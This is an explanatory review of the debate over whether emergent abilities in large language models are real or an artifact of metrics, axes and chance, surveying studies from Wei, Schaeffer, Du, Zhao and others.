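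These experiments show that smooth improvement and a suitable metric are enough to produce a curve like the published ones, and that the effect does not depend on language or on one type of network. They cannot show that the jumps in language models had the same cause, because in the image experiments the researchers knew that the networks improved smoothly by the original measure and chose the new metric to hide this. For the language models, whether improvement was smooth is part of the dispute.

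The two groups also chose their metrics differently. Schaeffer and colleagues invented the reconstruction score for this purpose and reported jumps for particular cutoffs. Brown and colleagues scored sums by exact match, a common way to mark arithmetic. A metric can exaggerate a jump whatever the reason for choosing it, but the fact that such a metric is easy to design is weak evidence of how often ordinary metrics exaggerate jumps.

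### Chance jumps among many curves

Schaeffer and colleagues raised another possible source of false jumps, the problem of multiple comparisons. Scores vary by chance, especially on short tests, so if researchers examine enough curves and report the most striking ones, some will look like jumps even if nothing unusual happened. Readers of such a report don't see how many curves the researchers examined.

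"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" estimates that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and puts the total at about a million combinations. Those figures multiply to 88,000. Even that is probably too high, since the whole benchmark has only about 40 preferred metrics and a single task is unlikely to use them all. Chance could still produce many apparent jumps with far fewer than a million combinations. If one flat curve in a thousand looked like a jump by chance, 88,000 flat curves would produce about 88 false cases, more than the 67 BIG-bench tasks on Wei's list.

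Chance could plausibly explain some of those cases. One of the tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so its score could easily land well above or below 50. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* excluded another task on the list, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and the results varied too much.

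However, chance cannot explain the best-known cases. GPT-3's score of 80.4 percent on three-digit addition, for example, comes from 2,000 problems and has a standard error of about one percentage point. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole list. If GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM were each tested on all 210 tasks, there were 630 curves, and chance would have had to produce a convincing jump in about one in ten of them. Testing the same models on new questions would help to identify jumps that came from lucky answers, because those should mostly disappear.

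Searching for metrics that make jumps disappear carries a similar risk. Schaeffer and colleagues reduced this risk in their language experiments by using their mathematical argument to predict which metrics would give smooth curves.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim

The three authors differed in how confidently they stated their conclusion. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming, though none of the three studies tested such a forecast. Koyejo was more cautious, saying in Quanta Magazine that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with what the models are doing. In a 2024 interview about their work, Miranda called the jump "a big function of the metric".

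Schaeffer and colleagues also made their wording more cautious. In a figure caption in the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the researcher's choice of metrics, rather than fundamental changes in the models, creates emergent abilities. In the published caption, they wrote that the choice of metrics can explain the observations without such changes. The experiments support the published wording better because they show a possible cause without ruling out others.

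Schaeffer and colleagues say in the published paper that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. They discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others under which real jumps could occur, because language data consist of many separate subtasks and larger networks can learn more of them. A model would be unable to do a task that requires several subtasks until it had learned them all. Schaeffer and colleagues found this idea interesting and left open whether it explains emergence.

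They also acknowledged that they could not run some of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. This excluded much of the evidence. Wei listed 118 tasks from BIG-bench and MMLU, and 93 of them emerged in PaLM or Chinchilla. PaLM accounted for 42 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks, and Chinchilla for all 51 of the listed MMLU subjects.

The last limitation they listed was that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and people's judgements may not change as smoothly as edit distance or the Brier score. They knew of no study that had measured whether people judge answers by a threshold, treating an almost right answer as no better than a completely wrong one.

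## Why do defenders of emergence prefer all-or-nothing scores?

Schaeffer and colleagues allow that the best metric depends on what people want. If so, people who want exact answers have a reason to prefer exact match. Wei made this point central to a reply to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). Wei accepted that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric, but denied that this made the jumps less significant.

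### Exact answers and partial credit

Wei argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants only 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit doesn't help to test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine used a similar sum to explain the Stanford group's opposing view. For 100 + 278, the answer 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34.

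Wei has a point that partial credit can be arbitrary. Suppose the correct sum is 1000 and each digit is one token. The answer 999 is off by one but has an edit distance of four, because three digits are wrong and one is missing. The answer 2000 is off by a thousand but has an edit distance of one. A metric based on numerical distance would reverse their ranking, and nothing about addition determines which ranking is right.

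Even without a uniquely correct rule for partial credit, however, critics can show that small models were already improving. They need only a measure that improves because the models are getting better at the task. For example, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric for unscrambling the letters of a word, since credit for matching words makes no sense when the task is to rearrange letters. Even if exact match is the right final score, the loss on that task improved in small LaMDA models that got almost every answer wrong, which is evidence of earlier progress.

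Users' needs also don't determine where a curve should start to rise. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 80.4 percent of three-digit additions right, and researchers counted the ability as having emerged. But a calculator that got one sum in five wrong would be useless. For someone who needs correct sums, none of the eight GPT-3 models could add, and the jump from 8.4 to 80.4 percent was between unreliable models. The user's standard is a reason to mark each answer right or wrong, but it doesn't show that the models changed abruptly from one size to the next.

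Wei also cared about the choice of metric because researchers work to raise benchmark scores. A benchmark that rewards near misses could lead them to build models that produce more near misses. This is a good argument for using exact match as a target, but Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics specifically for forecasting, which is a different purpose.

Commenters discussing Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong argued over whether all-or-nothing metrics are more natural than those that give partial credit. One pointed out that researchers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how scores would change with scale, and that nobody designed the BIG-bench tasks to produce jumps. The critics picked edit distance afterwards, to explain jumps that people had already seen. Another commenter replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and that researchers may have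 neglected it only because teachers don't usually mark students that way. This commenter also suggested checking whether edit distance and the Brier score keep giving smooth curves on new benchmarks, which would show that the critics did more than fit a curve to old results.

### When a smoother score would matter

Wei conceded that a surrogate metric, a smoother substitute for the score people care about, would be very significant if it could predict that score. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei and colleagues had been unable to use the loss curves they published in 2022 to predict when exact match would rise.

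The post outlines how such a forecast might work. A researcher records the loss and accuracy of several small models, extrapolates the loss to a large model, and converts the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. The conversion is the harder step because, if every small model scores near zero, the researcher has no examples of the losses at which accuracy is 20 or 50 percent. That part of the relationship has to come from theory or from other models. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a theoretical formula, but it relies on assumptions that they describe as false. In 2023 neither side had made the forecast that Wei asked for. A separate section covers later attempts.

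Wei also objected that smooth curves on some tasks don't show that all tasks have them. One BIG-bench task asks models to turn text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds, into ordinary spelling. Wei found that LaMDA's loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On modified arithmetic, the loss was only slightly smoother than the ordinary score.

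The kink in the loss is harder for the critics to explain than a jump in exact match. In their account, jumps appear because the metric distorts a smoothly falling loss, so a kink in the loss itself needs another cause. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics.

But Google also trained the largest LaMDA models on more text. According to Wei and colleagues' list, the versions with 8.6 and 29 billion parameters were trained on 132 billion tokens each, the 69-billion version on 292 billion and the 137-billion version on 674 billion. On the three written tasks they examined, including this one, the loss began to fall faster at roughly 27 billion parameters or above, which is about where the amount of training text began to grow. This kink is evidence against an explanation based only on the metric, but it doesn't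 show that size alone caused the change.

### Logarithmic axes and missing sizes

Other critics blamed the graphs. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023), the economist Gary Smith imagined that a model's percentage accuracy is 25 + 0.3X, where X is its number of parameters in billions. On an ordinary axis, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100 billion, but accuracy rises by 2.7 points in the first step and 27 in the second, so the line looks almost flat and then rises steeply. Smith admitted he did not know whether this formula describes real models.

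Readers complained that the line eventually passes 100 percent, which it does at 250 billion parameters. Smith responded in Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023) with a curve that fits the earlier numbers but levels off. The curve shows diminishing returns on an ordinary axis but still seems to rise sharply on a logarithmic one. Smith called both graphs sensible, since a logarithmic axis shows the effect of percentage increases in size, but maintained that simple extrapolation could predict the changes perfectly.

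Smith's own two curves show why that conclusion is too strong. Both match the numbers in the first article, but above 250 billion parameters one exceeds 100 percent and the other does not. Someone who had results only from the smaller models would need to know which formula was right before extrapolating.

Wei replied that a logarithmic axis suits model development because developers multiply the size each time. Wei also redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on an ordinary axis and reported that the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The table applies a similar check to Brown and colleagues' scores for three-digit addition. It shows how fast accuracy rose between neighbouring models per billion parameters added (the slope on an ordinary axis) and per doubling in size (the slope on a logarithmic axis).

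| Model sizes (parameters) | Points per added billion | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 6.7 billion | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 6.7 to 13 billion | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 0.4 | 19 |

Wei is right that the bend remains on a linear axis, where the slope increases about thirtyfold at 6.7 billion parameters. But the curve looks steepest between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis, and between 13 and 175 billion on a logarithmic one. How sharp a change looks therefore depends on the horizontal axis as well as the metric.

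Wei also tried a logarithmic vertical axis, and the curve kept its shape. That plot used the error rate because accuracy is often zero, and zero has no logarithm. This is a weak test, because poor models all have error rates close to 100 percent. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's error rate falls only from 99.85 to 99.1 percent between the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters, while its accuracy rises sixfold. That early progress is visible on a logarithmic plot of accuracy, like those of Schaeffer and colleagues, but barely visible on a logarithmic plot of error.

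In *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs* (2023), Carter, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, fitted an exponential curve to the arithmetic scores of the six smallest GPT-3 models. The curve predicted that the model with 13 billion parameters would score 5.43 percent, and it scored 7.1 percent. Carter concluded that the improvement was quite predictable.

This is better evidence than a redrawn graph, but it is one forecast of one known result, and whoever made it chose the type of curve after the answer was public. The method also does less well on a closely related test, three-digit addition. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of Brown and colleagues' six lowest scores predicts 3.8 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, and a straight line fitted to the scores themselves predicts 1.6 percent, but the true score was 8.4 percent. The exponential curve passes 100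 percent at about 30 billion parameters, so it is useless for forecasting the largest model. The straight line predicts 17 percent for that model, which scored 80 percent.

Carter also suggested that the true relationship might be a straight line, with random variation in training pushing individual models above or below it. A line from zero to GPT-3's highest score on three-digit addition would put the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 3 percent, but it scored 0.9 percent. The test had 2,000 problems, too many for the choice of questions to explain that gap. Random variation in training might explain it, but OpenAI published only one model of each size, so we can't check. Research by Zhao and colleagues makes the suggestion more plausible in general. They trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points, and only some learned a given skill. The share that learned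 it grew gradually with size, although each copy seemed to switch from failure to success.

Gaps between the model sizes tested may also make a jump look more sudden than it is. A model with 1,000,000 parameters is unlikely to guess at random while one with 1,000,001 gets 90 percent right, so testing enough sizes would presumably give a smooth curve. Wei called this reasonable in theory but maintained that scores are flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but Wei wrote that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

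GPT-3's addition scores support the second half of this reply better than the first. They were never flat, rising from 0.15 to 0.90 percent across the six smallest models. But the simple forecasts above were off by more than half for a model only twice as large as the biggest of those six.

Wei's last examples are tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. A logarithmic axis can't produce this pattern, because stretching an axis never turns a fall into a rise. Wei doubted that a new metric would make such curves smooth or predictable either. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for some of them. They sorted questions by difficulty and found that scores on hard questions first fell and then rose with scale, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then improved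 steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Scoring the groups separately can therefore give information about later performance that a flat average doesn't show.

### The hurdle

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with much of the critics' mathematics but not with their title. He compared a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

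Suppose the hurdle is 100 centimetres high and the height of an athlete's jumps varies with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle 2 percent of the time, one who averages 100 clears it half the time, and one who averages 110 clears it 98 percent of the time. A coach who recorded only successes would see almost no improvement until the average reached 90 centimetres, while a coach who measured each jump could see the improvement from the start and estimate when the athlete would succeed.

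So far the analogy favours Schaeffer and colleagues. But Barak denied that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, have several steps that must all succeed. A model that writes out a long chain of thought may go completely off track after one mistake. Similarly, a program with one fatal bug doesn't run, however it is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the need to get everything right to explain why exact match rises steeply on long answers, but they treated it as a property of the metric, while Barak treated it as part of the task.

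Barak then argued that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone or anything has solved it. A developer may be able to predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not. In the analogy, the coach knows that the athlete is getting stronger, but not which muscles the event needs or how high the bar is.

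An experiment that Barak ran with several colleagues shows the difficulty. They trained networks to compute a parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. During training, both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly. The network's weights on the relevant positions grew more gradually, so there was hidden progress to measure. But to measure it, a researcher must already know which positions are relevant, and that is what the network is learning to find. The experiment followed networks through training instead of comparing models of different sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about scale.

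For a task with a known solution, such as addition, the critics can compute the probability that a model gives to the correct answer without dividing the problem into steps. This works less well when there are many good answers, because a model can become better at writing proofs or programs without giving a higher probability to the tester's reference solution. Barak's argument is therefore strongest for long, open-ended tasks, while most of the evidence that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from language models concerns short answers and multiple-choice questions.

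The defense of all-or-nothing scores is also an argument about what people can predict. If each step of a task becomes a little more reliable as models grow, the chance of completing the whole task also changes smoothly, however steeply. Barak gives reasons why someone might fail to predict success, but they don't require a sudden change in the model.

### Three separate claims

Much of the disagreement comes from using "emergence" for three claims: that larger models have an ability small ones lack, that the change was sharp, and that nobody could have foreseen it. Wei and colleagues' definition contains only the first claim, but they infer from it ("thus") that extrapolation from smaller models can't predict the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the definition and then take sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergence, so they could refute both without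 refuting the definition.

Nobody in the dispute denies the first claim, as Quanta Magazine noted. It is easy to satisfy because, as Wei acknowledged, almost any task counts as emergent if one includes models with one or two parameters. Wei reported the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion to name a particular size below which the ability must be absent. The claim also depends on how developers train their models. Wei and colleagues mention that training models on tasks written as instructions lowered the scores of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 68 billion or more. Soon afterwards, other researchers obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

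An ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones without any sharp change. Wei cites chain-of-thought prompting as a popular example of emergence because it works worse than answering directly in small models and much better in large ones. Suppose that accuracy with the technique rises steadily from 10 to 60 percent over some range of sizes, while accuracy without it rises steadily from 20 to 40 percent. The technique begins to help at a definite size, a third of the way through the range, even though neither accuracy jumps.

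A gradual change can also take people by surprise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that an S-shaped curve is very hard to predict before its midpoint, even though it is perfectly smooth. A sharp change can also be predictable, as when the athlete's success rate rises sharply and the coach with the tape measure expects it.

Each side tends to argue for one claim and conclude another. Schaeffer, for example, told Stanford HAI that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming, but his evidence is about how sharply abilities appear, not whether people can predict them. Wei's arithmetic example shows that people want exact answers, but not that models suddenly became able to give them. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still defines emergent abilities as appearing suddenly past a threshold, then reports that others have contested the suddenness.

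*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the meaning of a continuous metric depends on how it relates to mastery of the task. A smooth curve may measure something other than the ability itself, as with LaMDA's Brier scores. This directly affects the first two claims, because both sides have to agree on what counts as having an ability before they can say when it appeared or how fast. The third claim needs less agreement. Two people who disagree about whether exact match is the right measure of addition can still predict the next model's exact-match score and compare their predictions with the result.

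## Do any jumps remain under continuous metrics?

If a jump comes only from the metric, it should disappear when researchers rescore the same models with a continuous one. Several groups have run this test since 2023, and some jumps remained. Most of these occur while a single model is training, or between copies of a model that differ only by chance. The 2022 claim was about models of different sizes, so most of these results bear on it only indirectly.

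The "mirage" paper does not report how many jumps remain under continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues cite it for the claim that 8 percent of the BIG-bench breakthroughs remain emergent, but that figure is the share of labelled cases that appeared under metrics other than exact match and multiple choice grade. Those metrics need not be continuous, and nobody had rescored the cases.

### A turning point in the loss

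In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on more text can beat a larger one. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, for example, outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU although its training took less compute. Pretraining loss is a model's average loss on the general text it trains on, and it depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training.

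The researchers trained 31 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. They evaluated the models on twelve test sets, six in each language.

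At the same loss, models of different sizes got about the same score on all twelve test sets. On eight of them, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (school maths problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four.

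MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of less than 0.4 percentage points. The flat stretch therefore cannot be due to too few questions.

Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The loss at which the models began to do better than guessing was about the same under both metrics as under accuracy.

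This is a turning point rather than a jump, because scores climb "gradually" once the loss falls below 2.2. The formula that Du and colleagues propose has the same shape. Performance is zero while the loss is above a threshold and rises as the loss falls further below it, and nothing in the formula makes performance jump at the threshold. The result is good evidence that an ability can be absent and then present, and that extending the flat part of the curve gives the wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence that abilities arrive suddenly.

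The two maths tests were never scored with a continuous metric. The critics' explanation is most plausible for these tests because they are scored by exact match.

All the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs, since no other model in the study reached it. Two families of openly available models could not add evidence, because the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

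Loss may not determine ability once the training text changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes work by Elhady and colleagues on adapting models to a new language. Two models reached the same perplexity but differed greatly on the tasks considered emergent.

### Does a falling Brier score show earlier progress?

On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score began to improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still worse than 0.75, the baseline for equal probabilities. Du and colleagues don't count any improvement above 0.75 as real improvement on the task. A critic could instead take the early improvement as the hidden progress that accuracy misses.

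This is too strict as a general rule. A model that always puts 100 percent on one option has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it guesses. If it picks the right option on 40 percent of the questions, it scores 0 on those and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.2. That is still far worse than 0.75, but the model has learned something about the questions.

The other continuous metric rules this out for their data. Write p for the probability of the correct option. Multiplying out the squares in the Brier score gives, for each question:

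Brier score = 1 − 2p + (sum of the squares of all four probabilities)

If the average of p stays at 0.25, the average Brier score is 0.5 plus the average sum of squares. That sum is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0.25 when it spreads its probability evenly. With the average of p fixed, the Brier score can therefore improve only if the model spreads its probability more evenly. In the example of the overconfident model, p would have risen from 0.25 to 0.40.

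Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the turning point. They were therefore right to discount the earlier improvement, though the two metrics together justify this, not the figure of 0.75. Judging the LaMDA curves the same way would require the average probability of the correct option for each model size.

Both metrics could still fail to show one kind of progress, because an average of 25 percent can combine gains on some questions with losses on others. Wu and Lo found this pattern when they sorted questions by difficulty.

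### Hundreds of copies of one model

Researchers usually train one model of each size, because large models are expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small model hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote each sum from the last digit to the first and received hints that marked each digit's position. Without this help, transformers rarely manage sums longer than those they trained on. The researchers used 200 seeds for every model size and varied the number of layers and their width separately. In another experiment, with 250 seeds per size, models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and then had to produce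 sequences of 60.

At the smallest sizes, every copy failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the share of copies that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those copies changed more gradually.

A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose that, at every model size, a copy that learns the skill scores 90 percent and a copy that doesn't learn it scores 5 percent.

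| Model size | Copies that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 16 | 80% | 73% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common score goes from 5 to 90 percent between sizes 4 and 8. Suppose each developer trains one copy of each size. Multiplying the chances shows that 55 percent of them would see a single jump from 5 to 90 percent, but in different places. The most likely place, between sizes 4 and 8, would come up only 21 percent of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 45 percent would see scores go up, down and up again.

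Zhao and colleagues found this variety in their counting experiment. The series of models with seed 93 showed a sudden jump, while the series with seed 205 rose almost in a straight line, though the training data and settings were the same. The same seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different shapes, so using one seed for all sizes does not make the models comparable.

Chance can also produce the U-shaped curves that Wei had used against the critics. When the researchers made the counting models wider, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of copies that learned to count fell and then rose. The copies that did learn kept getting better with width.

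One abrupt change across model sizes remained. On addition, no copy did well until the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, when a separate cluster of successful copies suddenly appeared. Single-layer models trained to count were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never handled longer sequences, however wide the models were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the sizes at which success first appears as the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeed only at larger sizes, so a developer with one model of each size would probably put the threshold too high.

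### A continuous substitute for exact match

The two clusters could themselves be a product of scoring. Zhao and colleagues had used exact match, which pushes scores towards 0 and 100 percent. They needed a measure that was just as sensitive to a single mistake but had no step in it, and chose the largest loss on any token:

error = average, over all test sums, of the largest token loss in the answer

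The loss for each token is computed given the correct tokens before it, and the error for an answer is its largest token loss. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the losses are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.92, so the error is 0.92. A slight change in any of these probabilities can change the error only slightly.

Averaging the loss across digits would have hidden the failures. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 at 39 positions of a 40-digit answer and 0.40 at the other, the average loss is a near-perfect 0.03, but the largest loss is 0.92.

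The addition models still formed two clusters under this measure, and also when the researchers used the lowest probability of any token instead of the largest loss. On counting, where failed copies are rarer and differ more from each other, the losses formed a broad bump above a long tail.

A continuous metric can still create an apparent jump. The exact-match formula p^L is continuous, but for 40 tokens it rises from 1.5 percent at a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9 to 45 percent at p = 0.98 and 96 percent at p = 0.999. A curve that steep can split the scores of a single group of copies into two clusters. The largest loss also depends only on the token a model predicts worst, so it is a harsher measure than the average loss that critics of emergence usually have in mind.

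### Two clusters on MMLU

This objection does not apply to the MMLU experiment, which uses ordinary loss. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the models on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 500-million-parameter version.

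When practice questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies got almost nothing right. At 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around or above 25 percent. Size had a similar effect. With 10 percent practice questions, the version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level every time.

The loss on MMLU also formed clusters. To check that these were not due to chance in 80 draws, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the 10 percent mixture, p < 0.001, meaning that a departure this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples if the losses had a single peak. The test does not show how many clusters there are or how far apart they lie. Among copies trained with 5 percent practice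 questions, the loss separated groups whose accuracies were all near zero. The copies' loss on their training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak, so the clusters were specific to the task.

The successful copies had learned something less impressive than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Guessing on a four-option test scores about 25 percent, so a model at that level may only have learned to answer with one of the four letters, while a model near zero fails to produce a valid answer at all. Zhao and colleagues also describe the gap between the clusters as a difference in following the format, with some additional knowledge in the copies that exceeded 25 percent.

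Du and colleagues also report accuracy on MMLU, but in their setup a model that has learned nothing scores 25 percent. The two groups therefore use the same name for different abilities, since the change in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is mainly from no usable answer to a guess, while in Du and colleagues' it is from a guess to something better. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues attribute the late start of improvement on MMLU to its difficulty, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning.

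Rebuilding the top of a trained network is also a limited substitute for training a new one. The 80 copies shared all their lower layers, so complete training runs may differ more or less than the copies did.

For one further test, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training examples fitted both rules, but the test used only sentences where the rules give different answers. Most three-layer copies scored around 70 percent, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer copies were more consistent, with most scoring 100 percent and some scoring 0. The losses again formed more than one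 cluster, which the dip test confirmed.

In this test, the average over seeds did not always rise gradually. When the researchers raised the share of sentences that favour the correct rule to 10 percent, the average score over all 80 copies jumped from near zero to about 80 percent.

### Sudden changes during training

Training checkpoints from the Pythia models give a closer view of when a single model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every training run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

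They tested four simple abilities with one prompt each: supplying the missing last item when a sequence appears a second time, repeating a word that occurred earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out from a sentence about two people which of them receives something. They counted an ability as present if the correct token was the most probable one.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to complete the repeated sequence. Some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for a long time, then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next.

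Probability is a continuous metric, but it can still make a steady fall in loss look sudden. If the loss on a token falls from 7 to 0 one unit at a time, its probability goes from 0.1 percent through 0.2, 0.7, 2, 5, 14 and 37 to 100. Most of the rise comes as the loss falls from 2 to 0. But the timing suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A rise from 2 to 80 percent in a thousand training steps, only 0.7 percent of a Pythia training run, would mean that the loss itself fell quickly, from 3.9 to 0.2.

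Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. Just before the ability appeared, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Just after, one head put most of its weight on the previous token and another on the item to be copied.

To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers took the two checkpoints on either side of the change. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention weights. Then they ran it through the earlier one, replacing one head's attention weights with the recorded ones, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Replacing the attention weights of up to 16 of the most effective heads at once recovered most of the later model's performance. The earlier model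 could already do the rest of the computation when given these attention weights.

Some improvement was likely because the researchers chose these heads for helping on the same prompt. A comparison across prompts is more convincing. In the models with 410 million parameters, the 16 most effective heads for two different copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, against about 5 percent for heads picked at random. In one of the seven models the researchers compared, the overlap was barely above the random level.

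The loss itself also dropped suddenly when the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task. The input was a string of 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct input bits, the flat stretches vanished. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge but learned the task within 1,000 steps with it.

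These drops show how a smooth overall loss can coexist with abrupt learning. Each drop is visible in the total loss when there are only 16 outputs, but the drops from many thousands of small skills, learned at different times, would blend into the smooth curve of a scaling law. This idea comes from the hypothesis by Michaud and others, which Schaeffer and colleagues had discussed, and Baherwani and colleagues take their results as support for it.

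The same blending can happen within a single task. Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same task become solvable at different points in training. The average over many prompts could therefore rise gradually, as it can under multiple choice grade. The researchers studied elementary abilities in small models and leave open whether more sophisticated abilities develop the same way.

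Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curves had no visible break, but statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words changed together at one point early in training, when the model began to produce words instead of fragments. The researchers regard these statistics as continuous measures that avoid the critics' objection. But a word is correct only if every letter is, so counting correct words is a form of exact match, and the objection still applies to that count.

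### Would pooling thousands of models hide a jump?

The largest study of the question found no sharp jumps on any of its twelve benchmarks as models grew. Sun and Wang's *Breaking myths in LLM scaling and emergent abilities with a comprehensive statistical analysis* (2025) used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. According to Berti and colleagues, it covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores rose and fell in waves, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one. Sun and Wang call this pattern gradual emergence.

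These thousands of models came from many developers and differed in training data and amount of training. Suppose ten families of models each jump from 25 to 65 percent on some test, but at different sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 billion parameters. The average over all families then rises by about 20 points with every tenfold increase in size, and the individual jumps are not visible in the pooled curve.

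Real model families differ in this way, as PaLM and GPT-3 did on BIG-bench. If Du and colleagues are right that the turning point depends on the loss, it must come at different sizes for models trained on different amounts of text, which would make their result compatible with Sun and Wang's.

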